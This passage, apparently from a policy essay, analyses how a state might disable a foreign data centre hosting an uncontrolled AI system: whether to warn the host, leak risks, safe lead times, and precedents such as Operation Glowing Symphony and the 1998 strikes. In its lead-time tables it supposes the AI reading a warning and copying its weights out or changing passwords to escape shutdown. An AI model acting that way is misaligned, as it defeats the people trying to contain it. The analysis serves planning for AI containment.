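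They recommend that analysts report separately how far the estimate might move within a set time, which they call its responsiveness. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, analysts put the chance that bin Laden is there at 70%. Within a month, these analysts expect a 35% chance of confirming it, a 15% chance of ruling it out, and a 50% chance of learning nothing new. In another scenario, the analysts have exhausted their sources and the estimate will stay between 60 and 80%. Waiting is worth much more in the first scenario, though every extra day also gave bin Laden a chance to notice the surveillance.

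H's engineers may be the only source that could settle the question for A within an hour. If A's own sources could do so just as quickly, A should use them first, because they are less likely to alert the operator.

### Made-up probabilities

Nobody has a record of past operations against uncontrolled AI systems that could be used to calculate s or c. The obvious objection to the model is therefore that A's officials could choose numbers that produce the answer they already want.

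The most tempting number to inflate is s. If A's cyber command promises a 90% chance of success and c is 0.6, A should stay silent unless R exceeds 1.2L. But only 57% of the statements that Friedman's officials rated 90% likely were true. If the true chance of success is also 57%, A should always warn. A's diplomats could be equally overconfident about H, though, and if h also falls from 0.9 to 0.57, A should again stay silent unless R exceeds about 0.76L. Discounting therefore favours one side only if A applies it to one department's estimates and not the other's.

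The defence-college results may also exaggerate the problem, because they come from quick survey answers, which Friedman describes as measures of intuition. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which were, if anything, too cautious. Training also seems to help. A randomly chosen group of the officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been, then made significantly better estimates, almost entirely because they were less certain.

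An official who avoids numbers and says that H "probably won't help" has still assumed a value for c. In survey experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* found that decision makers who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But people who had to produce the numbers became more overconfident, especially those who were already poor at estimating. It may therefore be sensible for A to have one group make the estimates and another make the decision.

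A can also judge simply whether c is above 0.64, without estimating exactly how likely H is to help. It may be clearly above that for a close ally with a good emergency service, and clearly below it for a government that has lied twice about the same operator. The model is of little use when c is close to 0.64, because an error of a few points in the estimate could change the result.

### Losses too large to compare

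Some people would set L at the end of civilisation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) expects that some leaders may contemplate physical attacks on data centres, on the grounds that letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world is more dangerous. The paper considers such attacks probably unnecessary. If L is as large as the end of civilisation, worrying about retaliation may seem pointless.

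Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that we can't estimate the probability of extreme disasters from experience accurately enough to keep the usual cost-benefit calculation finite. To get an answer, he had to impose a figure for how much society would give up to avoid ruin, and the answer depended heavily on that figure.

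Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied with the example of a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. On the assumptions behind Weitzman's result, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic. He also pointed out that an extreme loss should affect a choice only if the choice changes how likely the loss is, so if no policy can stop the worst asteroids, they are irrelevant to policy.

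A's model multiplies L by the difference a warning makes to the chance of success, so a large L doesn't automatically favour silence. Nordhaus suggests including ever more extreme events and checking whether the best policy stabilises, which it does here. The break-even value of c is 0.36 if L equals R, 0.50 if L is twice R and 0.61 if L is ten times R, and it never rises above 0.64. If L is enormous, A should ignore retaliation and choose whichever option is more likely to stop the system. If A thinks the host is 80% likely to help, that option is to warn it.

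An enormous L is a much bigger problem for the earlier decision about whether to act at all. An unannounced action has a lower expected loss than doing nothing if qsL is greater than m0R. If L is a thousand times R, this is true whenever q exceeds about 1 in 3,500, so by this test almost any rumour would justify an attack on a foreign data centre.

Decision theorists call this kind of result fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes it as too much sensitivity to the stakes and too little to the probabilities. A rule that uses only the median opinion avoids the problem, but it gives no weight to the catastrophe once any one view has more than half the probability. The paper therefore leans towards a compromise that trims the extremes.

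*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a different rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose c is 0.6, L is larger than R, and retaliation doesn't depend on whether the system survives. A then has a 65% chance of avoiding both losses if it warns and 56% if it stays silent, but a 68% chance of stopping the AI system if it warns and 70% if it stays silent. Neither option dominates, so the rule alone doesn't settle the choice. The paper argues that, under plausible conditions of uncertainty, the rule can reproduce most ordinary expected-value reasoning without the same problems with tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

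R can also be extreme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that fires missiles at a rival's data centre risks nuclear escalation. If A regards nuclear war and the system's survival as equally ruinous, it can ignore their relative sizes and maximise its chance of avoiding both. With the example's numbers, it should then warn if c is above about 0.44. R is much lower for a remote command against a small state without nuclear weapons, and A shouldn't use the missile figure to justify a warning it wants to give for other reasons.

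### Spending a surprise

Using A's secret access to the data centre now may reveal it, and that access might be useful again next year against a more dangerous system. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied this problem for double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. Their owner has to decide whether to risk them on today's event or keep them for a more important one.

Axelrod's answer is to use the resource only when the stakes pass a certain threshold. He illustrates this with a dice game in which a player can stop on the current roll or wait for a better one. Stopping on any roll earns $7 on average, waiting for a three or more earns $8.25, and waiting for a six loses $3. (These figures fit a game that charges $3.50 for each roll and pays $3 per spot.) Some patience therefore helps, but someone who insists on the perfect occasion can do worse than someone who doesn't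 wait at all. Axelrod also suspected that leaders may become overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes get large.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways into computer systems. Persistence is the chance that the access will still work in the next period if its owner doesn't use it now, and Stealth is the chance that it will still work if the owner does. The value V of the access is

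V = p(G + w × Stealth × V) + (1 − p) × w × Persistence × V,

where p is the chance that today's stakes reach the threshold, G is the average gain from using the access when they do, and w discounts the future.

In their example, the roll of a die sets the stakes and w is 0.9. If Persistence is 0.1 and Stealth is 0.05, the owner should use the access at once, whatever the roll. If Persistence is 1 and Stealth is 0.5, the owner should wait for a roll of four or more. High Stealth favours early use because the owner can probably use the access again. Rare but enormous stakes favour waiting.

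A's access probably has low Persistence, since the operator may fix the flaw or move the AI system at any time. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that others independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of browser flaws in three years, but that was before AI models could find unknown flaws on their own, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. In their model, more searching for flaws lowers Persistence and leads owners to use their access sooner. An uncontrolled AI system may also present the highest stakes A will ever face. Low Persistence and high stakes both favour using the access now, though not necessarily without a warning.

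If H cooperates, its engineers cut the cable and A doesn't have to use its secret access. Compared with silence, a warning preserves an expected c × w × (Persistence − Stealth) × V. The benefit is largest when the access is long-lived but would be obvious after one use. It disappears if H can tell from A's evidence how A got in, so A should decide before the warning which logs it can safely show.

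### The effect on the next host

In 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing trawler, China abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. China controlled 97% of world exports and might have kept this leverage over Japan for years if it had not used it. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China would have done better to wait for a more important dispute.

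The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges. The attack gained the attackers perhaps six months, but it also broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by cyberattack. They may have underestimated that harm because they probably didn't expect the code to escape and become public.

A silent operation in H could have similar effects. Other governments might inspect their data centres for foreign access, which A would dislike, or stop sharing information about AI incidents with A, which could be worse. Axelrod notes that deception tends to make a relationship less trusting and more hostile when the two sides are not in total conflict. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether fear of a surprise attack can reinforce itself, with each side becoming readier to strike first because it fears that the other will do so for the same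 reason. If H expects A to act without notice again, it may treat the next unexplained power failure as an attack and respond before the two governments can talk.

The model can include some of this harm. Suppose that R is 0.2L and H is 50% likely to cooperate. For this incident alone, silence is better by 0.045L. But suppose that seeing A act without warning H makes a friendly third state 60% likely, instead of 80%, to help in a later incident of the same size. A's expected loss in that incident then rises by 0.11L, even if A chooses the better option at the time. If A thinks such an incident is more than about 41% likely, it should warn H now.

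Acting silently could instead encourage restraint in other states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which the threat of sabotage leads countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI projects. A successful silent operation might make that threat more credible, and the next host might shut its system down before A has to ask. But the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the others were doing, and governments that have just discovered A's intrusion into their data centres have good reason to make their activities harder to observe.

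## Telling only some parties, or only part of the plan

A partial notification keeps information from people who might use it to save the AI system. It usually also keeps that information from people who could have helped, and who may work in the same building as the first group.

The United States faced a similar choice in 2016, and enough has since become public to follow the argument inside its government.

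### Operation Glowing Symphony

In 2016 the US military's Cyber Command planned Operation Glowing Symphony to sabotage the Islamic State's online propaganda. *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017), a Washington Post report based on interviews with about a dozen current and former officials, gives the fullest account. Cyber Command had obtained the passwords to several administrator accounts. It planned to log in, delete battlefield videos and other material, and change the passwords to lock out the group's media staff. The Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might be hosting such material, including some European allies.

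The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20*, in force at the time, required the consent of any country in which officials expected a cyber operation to have effects. It made exceptions for military actions the president had approved, self-defence (with notice afterwards), and cases in which the president decided that the need clearly outweighed the risk. Pentagon officials argued that they already had the authority to counter terrorists' use of the internet and didn't need anyone's permission. They may have had the first exception in mind, but this isn't clear from the public accounts.

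The CIA, the State Department and the FBI objected when they heard of the plan. In a series of meetings at the White House, CIA director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI director James Comey and director of national intelligence James Clapper argued that the United States had to give notice, especially to allies. Their agencies relied on those countries for help with police work, intelligence and counterterrorism. Defence Secretary Ash Carter, General Joseph Dunford of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), disagreed. The Pentagon insisted that the operation would harm nobody else. Its side also feared that a leak could tip off the Islamic State and help other adversaries discover what Cyber Command could do.

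US officials argued most about Germany, an important ally still upset by the disclosure that the NSA had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls. The United States eventually told about 15 countries but acted in only about five or six, so it told roughly ten governments about an operation that never reached servers on their territory.

No public record shows what the other 20 or so countries would have done with a warning, or how they reacted later. Only Germany's reaction is known, and not in detail. *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies* (Smeets, 2019) reports that the United States notified the German government "in some fashion" but did not ask for its consent, which caused much frustration. A host that is merely informed of a decision may resent it almost as much as one that learns of it afterwards. One of Nakashima's sources, a former US official, asked how Americans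 would feel if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning.

Officials also disagreed about the results. Intercepted messages showed that some militants had no idea what was happening to their accounts, and Cyber Command counted the operation as a success. About a month in, intelligence officers concluded that the effect was short-lived at best, because the group had restored the content or moved it to new servers. Outside researchers saw a dip in propaganda, but it began in mid-October, before the operation started, when the group was also losing its media staff in battle.

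Secrecy therefore gave the United States surprise but probably not a lasting result, since the Islamic State could copy its videos as easily as an operator can copy weights. A may have more reason for secrecy than the United States had, because H may want to keep its AI system, whereas few of the host governments probably wanted to keep the videos. But deleting videos doesn't put a hospital offline, so the Pentagon could more easily claim than A could that its hosts had nothing to prepare for.

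### How much of the delay was about notification

Cyber Command had planned to start at the end of September 2016 but began in November. Its own reviews don't establish how much of that delay came from the argument over notification. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, obtained and published the reviews.

US Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony* records that other agencies formally objected to the plan. Rogers took the objections he couldn't resolve to the defence secretary, and committees of deputies and cabinet members then debated them. The plan changed during this process. According to the review, the time this took prevented Cyber Command from doing something "as originally designed"; the text identifying what is redacted. But elsewhere it concludes that the compromise preserved the timing the operation needed.

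The censors also removed the subject of the main objections. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, couldn't determine how long or how serious the delay was. Former officials described two separate arguments to him. One was about telling allies, and the other was about what an official called "collect vs destroy". Intelligence agencies were learning from the group's online activity and would lose a source if Cyber Command wiped it. CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command’s growing pains* recounts Carter's later complaint that the intelligence agencies tended to delay or block useful cyber tools for this reason.

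Checking the targets was also slow, and US Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony* reports that agencies struggled to finish the required political and military assessments on time. Both tasks would have been necessary even if nobody had suggested telling a foreign government.

The timeline in Martelle (2018), *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, dates the concept for the operation to 12 September, the agreed notification plan to 4 November and the authorisation to 8 November. Notification was apparently one of the last questions that officials settled, so it may well have delayed the launch. The plan can't confirm this, because almost everything in it is blacked out except the contact details for Israel and the Netherlands.

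State A can't spend weeks arguing about notification. If its ministries start that argument only after they find an uncontrolled AI system, they may use up the whole period in which the system still depends on one building. Someone needs the authority to decide quickly, and US policy on who holds that authority has changed. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced PPD-20 with a policy that gave the Pentagon more freedom. According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the new policy largely prevented the State Department from informing host countries.

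The State Department then spent years trying to regain its say. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* reports that Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, thought more senior people from more agencies should review an operation if it carried a high diplomatic risk, was especially destructive or might set a precedent. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former chief lawyer, had no blanket objection to notifying hosts, but thought that sending each case to the White House would defeat the purpose of delegating. By November 2022 the Pentagon had mostly won, although it had to send the White House its plans well in advance and other agencies gained a formal way to dispute them.

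The question has come up again with private companies. A presidential memorandum of 2026 lets vetted companies take part in cyber operations against international criminal groups. According to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, the government must approve each operation and coordinate it with the State Department, among others. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the programme must respect US international obligations.

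By Daniel's criteria, disabling a data centre that a hospital uses would need very senior review. Corn's worry about speed also applies, since the weights could be gone before the reviewers met. A could partly satisfy both men by letting one senior official from each side decide jointly, with the head of government deciding if they don't do so within a time limit.

### The chance of a leak

The Pentagon's fear of leaks can be put into numbers. If A tells n states, and each leaks with probability p regardless of what the others do, the chance of at least one leak is

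1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each state's chance of leaking, p, is 5%, the chance that at least one leaks is about 54% for 15 states and 83% for 35. So even with recipients this reliable, A should expect a list as long as the Pentagon's to leak.

| States told | Each leaks with a 1% chance | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 47% |
| 15 | 14% | 54% | 79% |
| 35 | 30% | 83% | 97% |

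If the United States had known from the start which six countries it would act in, it could have told only those six and roughly halved the risk it took by telling 15. Better intelligence about the target's location therefore makes notification safer and the action more likely to work.

The 5% chance that any one country leaks is an assumption. No public account reports a leak by any of the 15 countries, but that is weak evidence that they were trustworthy. If each had a 5% chance of leaking, all 15 would stay silent 46% of the time, and even at 18% they would all stay silent about one time in twenty.

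Leaks are also unlikely to be independent. Several governments may receive A's message over the same compromised network, or one spy may work in an office that all of them use. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of leaking when the network is secure, which is 90% of the time, and a 41% chance when it is compromised. Each state's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one leak falls to about 23% for 15 states and 37% for 35, because leaks are concentrated in the times when the network is compromised. In the extreme case where either every state leaks or none does, telling 35 states is no riskier than telling one.

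This is less reassuring than it looks. When leaks have a common cause, choosing fewer recipients helps less and changing the channel helps more, so A might do better to send an envoy to six capitals than an encrypted message to three. One leak can also lead to another, for example if an official who is unsure what to make of A's message calls a colleague in a capital that A had deliberately left out. Such calls raise the 5% itself, as does every extra person who has to know. If ten people in a government read the message and each has a 1% chance of passing it on, the chance of a leak from that government is nearly 10%.

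The formula leaves out A's own officials, who may be the most likely source of a leak. About a dozen current and former American officials discussed Glowing Symphony with the Post within six months of its launch, while it was still classified. The formula also leaves out spies, who could learn of an operation without a leak by watching the target networks themselves. The reviews contain a heavily redacted passage about an adversary that "exploited" some opportunity during the operation, and NPR's *Newly Released Government Documents Detail U.S. Cyberoffensive On ISIS* (2020) discusses whether outsiders were watching the same networks to learn American methods.

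On the other hand, many leaks would not defeat the operation, because a leak does so only if it reaches someone who can save the AI system before A acts. If A cuts the outward link at noon on Tuesday and a minister tells a journalist that evening, the leak embarrasses A, but the weights are still on the disks. Governments told an hour beforehand have much less time to leak than governments told four days beforehand, so p should fall as the lead time gets shorter, though how fast is a guess.

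### Which office, and which allies

Telling H means telling particular people in H. A head of government can consent on H's behalf and keep a secret from the cabinet for a few hours, but needs someone else to disconnect the machines. The national cyber emergency team is useful because it knows whom to call at the data centre, but telling it is risky because its staff would normally start by contacting the owner of the affected machines. The foreign ministry is the customary channel, though a dozen people there may handle a diplomatic note.

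The hardest decision is whether to tell the defence ministry. Its officers are the people most likely to mistake the failure for the start of a war, so A risks the most by not telling them. But if H's army uses the AI system, they also have the strongest reason to protect it. A could ask the head of government not to tell the armed forces until the link is down, and to call them at that moment. The generals might then react before the head of government reached them.

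Secrecy is also risky for the person A tells. A prime minister who knew about the operation and hid it from colleagues may later be accused of letting a foreign power attack the country. Some leaders would probably prefer not to know. Others might agree in private and protest in public, leaving A unable to prove that they consented. A should at least ask for a written record that both sides keep.

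One reason to tell allies other than H is that they may be using the same machines. Martelle told NPR that Cyber Command had to check that a server it wanted to take down wasn't a source for another agency's surveillance, and had to avoid interfering with other countries too. If an ally has been reading the AI system's traffic for months, disconnecting the system would end that access, and the ally may know things that would change A's mind about the target.

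An ally may also be better placed to act. In slides from November 2016, US Cyber Command (2016) discussed a proposal to have allied partners deal with some Glowing Symphony targets themselves. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, explains that partners sometimes have better access or work under less restrictive laws. Cyber Command noted that a partner's own checks might not reveal whether its action would disrupt someone else's, and recommended a standing agreement to address this. A's best partner might be the operator's home government, a country whose engineers maintain the site's network equipment, or a country whose word H trusts more than A's.

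Telling allies but not the host state can cause more offence than telling nobody. If the host learns that four of its neighbours knew a day earlier, the acting state can hardly claim that secrecy was essential. The acting state should therefore tell an ally only if the ally has something to do, such as cutting a cable or watching its own territory for copies of the AI.

Whom A warns can influence where dangerous systems end up. Smeets points out that adversaries have good reason to route their operations through countries that are friendly with the United States but don't want American forces operating in their networks. An operator who wanted protection from A might likewise rent machines in a country that A is reluctant to offend and whose government takes days to answer. If A promises to consult every ally first, such countries become more attractive.

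### What to leave out of the message

A warning can cover the threat, the target, the method and the time. PPD-20 directed American officials seeking consent to reveal only what secrecy and the protection of intelligence sources and methods allowed. Under such a rule, A would still have to decide which details matter most.

| Left out | What the omission protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | A's sources, and the secret that H has a powerful AI system on its territory | H can't check the alarm and has little reason to help; its consent may not be valid |
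| The target | The weights, if people who don't yet know the address would pass it on | H's engineers can't isolate the machines, and the hospital doesn't know that it is affected |
| The method | A's access and tools, and the weak point that H could otherwise close | H can't work out what else will fail, or distinguish the operation from a wider attack |
| The hour | Surprise against guards and other measures that H can't keep up for long | The hospital has to stay ready for days, and H's forces stay on alert |

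Leaving the target out of a warning protects less than it seems to. If A warns H's government that a dangerous AI system is running "somewhere in the country" and the message reaches the operator, the operator will recognise itself, but H's honest officials won't know which of forty data centres A means. They might ask every operator whether it has noticed anything odd, which would spread the warning far more widely than naming the target would have. Leaving the target out makes sense only if A has reason to think the message will stay within a small group.

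Hiding the hour does little to prevent copying over a fast link. An operator who hears that A will act "in the next three days" won't wait until the third day to start a 13-minute transfer. Hiding the hour works better against defensive measures that tire people or use up supplies, such as double guard shifts or running a site on its generators. At a capped site, where a copy takes 22 hours, an operator who doesn't know the hour might start copying early, and A could see the traffic and act at once.

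The method is the easiest detail to leave out, because A can describe the effect instead. "The building will have no outside connection for six hours from noon" gives the hospital nearly everything it needs without revealing whether A will use a stolen password or send a diver to cut a cable. It does reveal that the plan involves the network. If the operator has a backup satellite link, even that may be too much to disclose, and A would have to tell only the hospital and hope the operator doesn't find out.

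A could also give a false reason. In Glowing Symphony the Americans deliberately caused problems that looked like ordinary IT trouble in order to confuse an enemy, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. A short statement that is true but incomplete is safer for patients than a false explanation. A hospital that expects a short technical fault may wait it out or switch to a backup server in the same building, and an engineer trying to help may hurry to repair what A has just broken.

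The threat is usually the worst thing to omit, because without it A is asking H to accept an attack on a commercial building for no stated reason. A can withhold its sources and still describe what the AI system has done, ideally with one piece of evidence that H's engineers can check.

### Telling the landlord but not the operator

Courts have long hidden plans from one party while telling others. In the United States a judge can issue a temporary order after hearing only the side that asks for it. Judges have issued several such orders in cases about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers like Trickbot, usually because criminals who were warned would move elsewhere, as Microsoft argued in the No-IP case. ICANN's *DNS Abuse*, a set of slides on digital crime, calls an order without notice "a very extraordinary remedy", for which the applicant must show that immediate and irreparable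 harm would otherwise follow. In 2010 Microsoft's sealed order against the Waledac botnet cut off more than 270 web addresses before the defendants knew of the case, reportedly the first use of this tactic against a botnet, according to ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*.

A case from 2009 is closer to A's problem because it involved data centres. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, accused a hosting company called 3FN of knowingly serving criminals. The people who controlled 3FN were outside the United States, but its servers were in American data centres owned by others. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) that 3FN had carried on despite security experts' requests to stop, and that it was likely to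 move its harmful code or warn its criminal customers if it heard about the case.

The judge therefore told 3FN's landlords but not 3FN. The data centres had to disconnect 3FN's machines from the internet and every other network immediately, without notifying 3FN. They also had to secure the area around the machines and suspend 3FN's access passes. The companies that connected 3FN to the internet had to cut it off too, and FTC staff could enter the buildings to check compliance. An order like this would stop anyone from removing the weights over the network or on a portable drive, and it would preserve the disks for A's experts. In the invented case, it would also let the landlord leave the hospital's and the bank's machines running.

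It works only if the landlord and the operator are different companies and the landlord isn't more loyal to its tenant than to the court. If the operator owns the building, as large AI companies often do, H would have to go to the telephone company that supplies the outside connection or to the power supplier, and neither can stop someone from carrying a drive out.

The secrecy in these cases was brief and came with conditions. The government obtained the US District Court for the District of Alaska's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2017) against Levashov's network, Kelihos. The order forbade the companies that manage internet addresses to warn him, but it expired after a week, when he could appear and argue against it, and the government had to give him the court papers. In the meantime, the judge allowed the government to record which infected computers tried to make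 contact, but not the content of their messages.

A judge who hears only one side can still be misled, as in the No-IP case. Boing Boing's *How Microsoft hacked trademark* (2014) objected to the closed hearing in that case. A later hearing helps a wrongly accused company only if what it lost can be restored. This is another reason to cut the link first and leave the disks alone until the operator has been heard.

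### Could an outside body act as the judge?

In all of these cases the judge belonged to the country where the order took effect. The 3FN order bound the data centres because they were in the United States, even though 3FN's owners were not. So if H's government is friendly, A can give its evidence to a prosecutor in H, who can ask a court there for a secret order against the operator, without involving an international judge. Only a few people in H need to know, and the action is then H's own. But the court in the No-IP case took a week, so to act quickly enough H would need an emergency judge who can decide by telephone.

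If A doesn't trust H's government, it would need a body outside H that could examine the evidence in secret. Existing bodies are badly suited to this. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, and it notifies the other state when a case is filed. The UN Security Council can bind H, but it has 15 members, so under the same 5% assumption a secret request would have a 54% chance of leaking. Any of the five permanent members could also veto the request, and H might be on the Council itself.

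The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how far states have been willing to go in limiting warning. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" through the treaty's organisation, but the suspected state still gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors reach its border. That may be too little time to clean up a chemical plant, but it is enough to send the weights in the invented case over the open link 54 times.

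A small panel could be faster. With three members, each with a 5% chance of leaking, the risk of a leak would be about 14%. The panel could test A's evidence, ask whether A had considered a security test or a wrong address, and refuse to support anything beyond a disconnection of, say, 48 hours. It could also insist that H and the operator get a hearing before anyone wipes the disks. These checks would give the panel some chance of catching a false alarm before it affected the hospital.

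The panel still couldn't order the people in the building to act and keep quiet, which was the most useful thing the American judges did. It also couldn't consent for H, so A's operation would need the same legal excuse as before. H would have no reason to respect a panel it hadn't helped to choose, and A could be tempted to fill it with friends. The panel's members would need to see secret intelligence at an hour's notice, and governments rarely show such intelligence to outsiders.

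A panel without power over H might be useful as a witness. If, before the link went down, it had recorded A's evidence, the stated limits of the operation and the time of the request, A could show H that it hadn't made up the AI system afterwards to excuse sabotage. This would help most with a host that distrusts A but trusts at least one member of the panel.

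## Telling the host as the action starts

A message sent as the action starts should tell H's leaders who is acting and why. It has to arrive when it is too late for anyone to save the weights but before the leaders have to decide how to respond, and that interval is short.

If this works, A gets much of the calming effect of a warning and keeps most of its surprise. But a message sent ten minutes too early can leave time for someone to move or copy the weights, and if it arrives ten minutes late, the host may already have put its forces on alert.

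### How short the notice has to be

A can work out the longest safe lead time from the fastest thing that anyone could do with the message. For each possible response, A adds the time the message takes to arrive to the time the response takes. The smallest total is the limit. A then subtracts the time its own action needs to take effect, and a margin for error:

safe lead time = smallest (arrival time + response time) − time for the action to take effect − margin.

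In the invented case, the AI system could send a compressed, 0.5-terabyte version of its weights over the 10-gigabit link in 6 minutes 40 seconds. A has to assume that the system would read the message at once, whereas an engineer at the operator would first have to hear from someone in H's government.

| Response | Message arrives after | Response takes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer changes the passwords A relies on | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
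| AI system sends out a compressed copy | 0 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Engineer sends out a compressed copy | 3 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 9 minutes 40 seconds |
| Engineer puts a compressed copy on a portable drive | 3 minutes | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 11 minutes 20 seconds |
| H's police reach the cable to guard it | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |

The copying times follow from the speed of the link and the drive. The other figures are guesses.

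Suppose A's action takes a minute to work and A wants a two-minute margin. If A plans to cut the cable, new passwords won't stop it, so the safe lead time depends on how quickly the AI system can copy itself, and is 3 minutes 40 seconds. If A plans to send a remote command using stolen passwords, the safe lead time is only two minutes, because the engineer could change the passwords before the AI system finishes copying itself. An AI system with the right access might change the passwords itself in seconds, in which case no lead time is safe.

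Sometimes A has to cut the link before it tells H. The danger may lie in a small file of additions to a public model, which can be copied quickly, or a copy may be 90% finished when the message arrives and need only another 40 seconds. A can rarely rule out either case, so the sensible default is probably to call H just as it cuts the link.

How late the call can come depends on what H sees. A severed cable looks like an ordinary outage at first, and H's ministers may not hear of it for ten minutes or more. A missile shows up on radar before it lands, and India's stray missile was in the air for less than seven minutes. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes AI incidents that could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible.

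The people in the building will know something is wrong when the link goes dead, and they could copy data onto a portable drive while A's ambassador is still explaining the action to H. A therefore needs H to post police at the doors as soon as H answers the phone, which is a good reason not to delay the call.

### Pakistan, August 1998

On 20 August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan, 13 days after the bombings of its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The missiles came from ships in the Arabian Sea and had to cross Pakistan. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons that May, so a Pakistani officer who saw the missiles on a screen might well have thought India had fired them.

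Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, later said that Pakistan got no advance notice because the Americans "didn't trust the Pakistani army to not be penetrated". The army had very close relations with the Taliban, he said in remarks reported by Dawn. Instead, General Joseph Ralston, the second most senior American officer, went to dinner with General Jehangir Karamat, the head of Pakistan's army. As the missiles headed into Pakistani airspace, Ralston told Karamat that they were coming and that they weren't Indian.

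The dinner solved most of the problem of delivering the message. Karamat could see who was speaking to him, and Ralston didn't have to find him at the crucial moment. Karamat could also give orders to the people watching the radar, so the message had to pass through few people.

The timing was riskier because the crossing took more than an hour. Missiles of that type fly at about 880 kilometres an hour, and the camps were nearly 1,000 kilometres from the coast. Someone who heard about the missiles early could have telephoned a friend near the camps. Osama bin Laden survived, and the 9/11 Commission recorded speculation in Washington that a Pakistani official had sent a warning, but it did not establish that anyone had. An hour would be far too long for A. If A ever used missiles that had to fly over H for that long, it would need to cut the data centre's link before the missiles appeared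 on radar.

Ralston's message to Karamat could stop the army from retaliating against the wrong country, but it did nothing to help Pakistan's prime minister and other politicians answer an angry public. Constable (1998) reports in *U.S. Strike Is Blow to Pakistan's Rulers* that the strikes upset a government that was trying to please Muslim voters and neighbours without losing its Western donors. Several of the camps had been full of young Pakistanis.

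### Qatar, June 2025

On 23 June 2025, a day after American bombers attacked Fordow and two other nuclear sites, Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. They were launched shortly before 8 p.m. local time. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that the United States and its partners intercepted 13 and let one go because it didn't seem to threaten anything. (Satellite pictures later showed that a missile had destroyed a communications dome at the base.)

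According to The Jerusalem Post, a regional source told Reuters that Iran informed the United States through two diplomatic channels hours before attacking a US base in Qatar, and that it informed Qatar too. Another Reuters item, in LBCI's *Iran informed Qatar in advance of strikes on US bases* (2025), links this notice to the closure of Qatar's airspace. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the airspace closed hours before the attack and quotes President Trump thanking Iran for "early notice", which he said had prevented any deaths or injuries. Five hours after the attack, he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

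A notice of several hours, like Iran's, is advance notification. Iran apparently wanted to be seen to respond without killing anyone, so it lost little when the defenders used the time to prepare and shot down nearly everything. A, by contrast, could lose the weights in that time. Iran's notice was still far shorter and more discreet than the public deadline it gave technology companies in March 2026.

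The Americans had good reasons to believe the message. Diplomatic sources told CBS News that they expected the attack, and American and Qatari officials had met over the weekend to prepare for it. Iran also had a record of giving notice. Iraq's prime minister said that it had notified him in 2020 before it fired at American troops in his country. A would probably be sending such a message for the first time, about an event that nobody in H expected, so it would need to supply more proof.

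A regional diplomat told The Jerusalem Post that once the United States had the details, Israel, which was then at war with Iran, also learned when Iran would attack and what it was likely to target. If H has close allies, A should assume they will know within the hour and should have its own explanation ready for them.

Qatar's foreign ministry still called the attack "a flagrant violation" of its sovereignty, according to WHYY's *Iran launches missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar and Iraq*, but Qatar didn't strike back. The best response A can probably hope for from H is also a furious statement without a military strike.

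### Norway, January 1995

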